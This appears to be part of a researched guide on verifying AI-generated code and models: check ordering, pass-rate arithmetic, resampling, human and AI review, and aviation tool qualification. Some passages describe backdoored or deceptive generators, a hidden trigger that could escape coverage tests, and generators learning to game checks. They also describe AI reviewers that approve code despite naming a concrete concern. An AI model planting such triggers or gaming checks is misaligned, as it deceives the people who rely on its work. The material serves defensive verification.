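The riskiest artifact to check is a small language model that started as a copy of the generator and was then trained on the generator's output. The checker can train a second copy on answers from an unmodified model and compare how the two behave, as Dubiński and colleagues did with their control. The comparison should use the instructions and requests the model will receive in real use. Direct questions can miss a trait, since some students that never named their animal when asked still mentioned it in stories. Even then, the checker can find only the traits that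 the requests bring out.

A decision tree fitted to generated labels doesn't share a starting model with the generator, so this mechanism shouldn't apply to it, though none of these studies tested trees. The tree will still learn whatever mistakes the labels contain.

### Choosing a form that can be inspected

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give some models faults that no efficient test can find.

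The generator can pass on its errors and biases, which is a strong reason to decide on the artifact's form before asking for it. Testing a neural network can't rule out sabotage by whoever trained it, but a person can read all 16 rules of a small decision tree. The tree has to stay small, because nobody will read ten thousand rules carefully. Readable rules can still be biased, but they show which inputs each decision uses, including likely proxies such as postcodes.

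A simple artifact can be less accurate than a complex one, and its mistakes harm the people it misjudges. A decision tree that is three percentage points less accurate than a neural network makes 30 more mistakes per thousand cases. If the difference is that large and sabotage is unlikely, the network may be the better choice. For tasks such as recognising speech, no small set of rules works. The user then has to rely on control over the training, with a known starting model, known data and a trainer who has no reason to cheat.

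### When one generator writes many artifacts

People also write biased rules, so functions written by people need the same tests as generated ones. Bui and colleagues point to two systems that people designed and that produced discriminatory results: COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, and the Dutch welfare benefits system. None of the studies of generated decision code described here had programmers write the same functions for comparison, so they can't show that generated code is more biased than human code.

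A generator's faults can spread further than those of a single human author. Suppose ten employers each use a screening rule that wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten. If the rules make independent mistakes, all ten employers will reject only one suitable applicant in ten billion. If they all use the same rule, all ten will reject one in ten. Real cases fall in between, because human authors share prejudices and a generator doesn't write the same rule every time.

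Rabbi and colleagues found some evidence that each generator consistently favours particular groups. Racially biased functions tended to favour Black people when GPT-3.5 wrote them, white people when Google's codechat-bison did, and Asian people when CodeLlama did. Organisations that use the same model may therefore disadvantage the same groups without knowing of each other. The study didn't measure how often separate functions reject the same individuals, so the size of this effect is unknown.

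A common source also makes faults easier to trace. Once someone finds that a model gives extra points to men, they can use one test to check everything the model has written for the same fault. This works only if each organisation records which model and request produced each artifact and keeps the tests for reuse.

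## Combining the checks into a decision to accept

None of the checks catches every kind of fault, but running all of them on every artifact would be wasteful. It makes sense to start with the quickest ones. If 50 of 100 artifacts are faulty and the first check catches 80% of those, it eliminates 40 artifacts before anyone spends time on the slower checks.

### The order of work

Someone other than the generator first writes down the requirement. The checks then follow, roughly in order of cost.

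| Check | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Known insecure patterns, packages that don't exist | Wrong results, flaws that no rule describes |
| Held-out tests | Wrong results on typical inputs and at boundaries | Rare failures, planted triggers, requirements nobody tested |
| Specification review | Missing or contradictory requirements | Faults in the code |
| Regeneration and comparison | Slips in one version, ambiguous requirements | Mistakes that all the versions share |
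| Proof | Any violation of a stated property, on every permitted input | Unstated properties, faults in the surrounding system |

For a predictive model, the held-out tests are cases with known outcomes, and a proof can cover properties such as "higher income never lowers the score".

A proof for a short function can cost about a dollar, far less than an hour of an expert's time on the specification. The proof still comes last, because a change to the specification would mean redoing the proof.

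### What a pass is worth

Suppose a fraction f of artifacts are faulty, a check catches a fraction c of the faulty ones, and sound artifacts always pass. The faulty share of accepted artifacts is then

f(1 − c) / (f(1 − c) + 1 − f).

If 10% of 1,000 artifacts are faulty, and a check rejects 80% of the faulty ones and none of the sound ones, 20 faulty artifacts pass along with 900 sound ones, so about 2.2% of accepted artifacts are faulty. If 50% are faulty, the same check passes 100 faulty artifacts and 500 sound ones, and the share rises to about 16.7%.

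The value of a pass therefore depends on the generator as well as the check. The best estimate of f comes from similar artifacts that the same model wrote and someone later checked thoroughly. Even 10% may be too low, since on the hard security tasks described earlier, the best agent produced working, secure code only a quarter of the time.

Real checks also reject some sound artifacts. If a check rejects half of them, only 450 of the 900 pass, and the faulty share of accepted artifacts rises from 2.2% to 4.3%. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. It found that programs that reject everything caused 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. Running a new check on a few artifacts known to be sound will expose this problem.

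### Generating again until something passes

If an artifact fails, the user can ask for others until one passes. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of being faulty, regardless of earlier attempts. The first artifact to pass is then a random draw from all those that would pass, so the chance that it is faulty is still 2.2%.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let a be the probability that an attempt is sound and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all. The probability of ending up with a sound artifact after at most N attempts is

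(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>).

Here a is 0.9 and s is 0.92. A second attempt raises the probability from 90% to about 97%, but further attempts can't raise it above a/s, or 97.8%. They make it more likely that something passes, but they don't improve the quality of what passes.

When tasks differ in difficulty, an artifact that passes only after repeated attempts is more likely to be faulty than one that passes on the first. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with 10% of attempts faulty, and half are hard, with 90% faulty. Suppose also that the checks pass every correct artifact and 20% of faulty ones. Then 16.7% of the artifacts that pass on the first attempt are faulty, compared with about 62% of those that pass only on the third, because two failures suggest that the task is hard.

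Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models try up to 200 times to pass a weak set of tests on short Python tasks, then used stronger tests to find the wrong programs that had passed. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. The models are old, but the argument depends on the mix of tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where answers that passed only after many attempts were more often wrong.

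Feedback increases the share of accepted artifacts that are faulty if the generator learns from it what the check looks for. If the check then catches only 40% of faults, that share rises from 2.2% to 6.3%, even if the generator makes no more mistakes than before. A user should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance, record how many were needed, and hold back some tests until the end.

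### Adding a second check

Suppose 100 of 1,000 artifacts are faulty, a second check also catches 80% of faults, and an artifact must pass both checks. The number of faulty artifacts accepted then depends on how often both checks miss the same faults.

| What the second check misses | Faulty artifacts that pass both | Faulty share of accepted artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| The same faults as the first | 20 | 2.2% |
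| A fifth of the faults that the first missed (independent misses) | 4 | 0.4% |
| Only faults that the first catches | 0 | 0% |

Two checks of different kinds can catch more faults together than they would if their errors were independent, while two similar checks may catch hardly more than one. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking a majority vote among judges can even increase the share of accepted artifacts that are faulty, if it raises the acceptance rate for faulty artifacts by a larger factor than the rate for sound ones. Requiring an artifact to pass every check does not let in more faulty artifacts than a single check would, though it will reject more sound ones.

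*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests when AI reviewers miss the same faults. Claude found all five textbook faults planted in short Python functions, such as a wrong leap-year rule. When the faults depended on a particular business's rules and the reviewers had no specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100% across the functions and four models from three families. Each experiment used only five functions, but the cause is clear enough, since a reviewer can't detect a violation of a rule it has no information about.

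*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes judging a check by the source of the requirement it applies. On this view, another language model's answer is external but not independent, because the two models can make related mistakes. An execution result or a measured value is a better standard.

### How well people review generated code

Many organisations rely on a person reading the code as the last check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault but passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

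The participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide than their confidence, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on faults they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

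These faults had already passed an automated check, so the 39% is a rough measure of how many of the remaining faults a reviewer catches. In the running example, a reviewer with that catch rate would lower the faulty share from 2.2% to about 1.3%. That is worth having, but an independent check with an 80% catch rate would lower it much more.

Reviewers miss faults in human code too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla's projects in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in approved changes. Complexity seems to matter more than authorship. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, which is a reason to prefer small artifacts.

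Reviewers may not apply the standards they report. Of the 239 practitioners that Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined projects at 224 organisations, found that by June 2026, AI-assisted changes received only 36% as many human comments per thousand lines as all changes had in early 2024. Other changes received 46% as many. Longer changes could explain part of the decline, so it doesn't prove that reviewers became careless.

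AI reviewers have a different weakness, in that they sometimes name a specific functional concern and approve the code anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models did this in 163 reviews of plausible but wrong patches. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a concrete input and output or the result of a command. These findings support the earlier advice to give a model's specific concerns more weight than its approval. Human reviewers should work out the expected results for some inputs and run the code on those inputs before they approve it.

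### The aviation precedent

Aviation has long had a rule for using a tool without trusting it. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330 is its companion for developers' tools. In its 2017 circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, the FAA, the US regulator, accepts them as one way to show that software meets its rules.

To *qualify* a tool is to produce evidence that developers can rely on it instead of carrying out a step themselves. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool that could introduce errors needs no qualification if developers verify its output independently. Compilers usually need none, because developers test the compiled program. A code generator for the most critical software has to meet 76 objectives if nobody reviews its output.

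The exception moves the work to the output. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. *DesCert* (2022) lists the kinds of evidence that developers supply:

- links from each requirement to the code and tests for it
- tests derived from the requirements and run on the compiled program
- analysis showing that the source code has no run-time errors

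Developers also measure coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests run, and this can help against a deceptive generator. The tests would not run a branch that executes only for one secret number, and nobody could trace that branch to a requirement. A trigger hidden in a table of constants or an arithmetic formula could still go undetected, because ordinary tests would run that code.

According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a bounded model checker, aircraft developers who rely on the tool's verdict without checking it independently must qualify the tool, and may have to requalify it after each release that changes what it can do. Verification tools usually have only 14 qualification objectives to meet, because they can miss an error but can't introduce one into the aircraft.

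The principle also applies to language models because it doesn't depend on how the tool works. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified" (EASA, 2026).

A language model differs from a compiler in other ways. A compiler translates a precise program, while a language model often has to infer what a vague request means. Training may also have rewarded the model for passing tests, whereas a compiler isn't designed to make the developer's tests pass. And if the same model writes the code, the requirements and the tests, the verification is no longer independent. A team that has only a short prompt and a passing test suite has not done what the aviation rule requires.

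### Matching the evidence to the harm

If 10% of artifacts are faulty, 45 sound ones pass a single check for every faulty one that does. Accepting those that pass is worthwhile on average only if a faulty artifact does less than 45 times as much harm as a sound one does good. A second, independent check raises that limit to 225 times.

An error in a script that totals monthly sales for an internal meeting might take a few hours to correct. But a rule that calculates drug doses could kill someone if it is wrong, so neither limit is nearly high enough for it.

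| Evidence | Sales script | Dose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out tests | Past months, with totals that match the accounts | Doses worked out by a pharmacist, every boundary, and many random inputs |
| Specification review | A quick read by the user | Pharmacist and engineer, using deliberately wrong outputs |
| Regeneration | Optional | At least one other model, with every disagreement explained |
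| Proof | No | Dose never exceeds the maximum and never rises as kidney function falls |
| Limits in use | Read-only access to the data | Refuses missing or implausible inputs |

Random tests alone can't show that the dose rule is safe. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about one in 10,000. A hospital system that used the rule 50,000 times a year could still give about five wrong doses a year.

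A proof that a rule meets its specification also leaves gaps. Suppose the rule sets a dose of 10 mg per kilogram, up to 500 mg, and a nurse enters a 30 kg child's weight in pounds. The rule receives 66 and returns the maximum of 500 mg, as specified, but the right dose is 300 mg. Someone therefore has to test the entry form along with the rule. Before relying on the rule, the hospital should also run it alongside the existing procedure without acting on its doses.

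### Records, signatures and disagreements

The record should let another person repeat the decision without asking the generator anything. It needs:

- the exact artifact, and any edits people made to it
- the generator's version and the full request
- the requirement, tests, proofs and versions of the checking tools
- the number of attempts and the result of every check, including failures
- any concern that remains open, and the reason for accepting it

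*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that labeling code with its origin does not verify the code or establish who is responsible for it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% of practitioners gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one.

The person who will maintain the sales script can sign off on it. For the dose rule, a pharmacist should sign off on the requirement, and an engineer should sign off on the evidence that the code meets it. The engineer should not be the person who prompted the model, because that person may read the code as doing what they meant to ask for.

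When checks disagree, a failure still matters even if every other check passes. Someone should reproduce it and work out the right result from the requirement. If a proof succeeds but a test fails, the specification may omit something, the test may be wrong, or the fault may lie outside the verified code. If nobody can explain the disagreement, the dose rule stays out of use, though the owner of the sales script might accept it with a note.

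Every check should be run again after a repair, including those that passed. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes what it calls rare cases where changes made after an AI review broke working code.

### When to check again

A new version of the generator doesn't affect an artifact already in use, because the artifact hasn't changed. But if someone regenerates it, the old results no longer apply, and the estimate of f may be wrong too. The security checks matter here because Santos de Moura and colleagues found old flaws returning in newer models.

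If the requirement changes, the work starts again from the specification. The FAA circular asks developers who modify approved software to analyse what the change affects and which verification to repeat. For a small artifact, repeating all the verification often takes less effort than this analysis. A new compiler, library or interpreter also requires new tests, because the same source code may behave differently.

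Changed data can make an artifact unfit even if its code stays the same. A predictive model needs to be retested on recent cases, and a program needs new random tests if its users start sending different inputs. A hospital should recheck the dose rule before it starts treating newborns.
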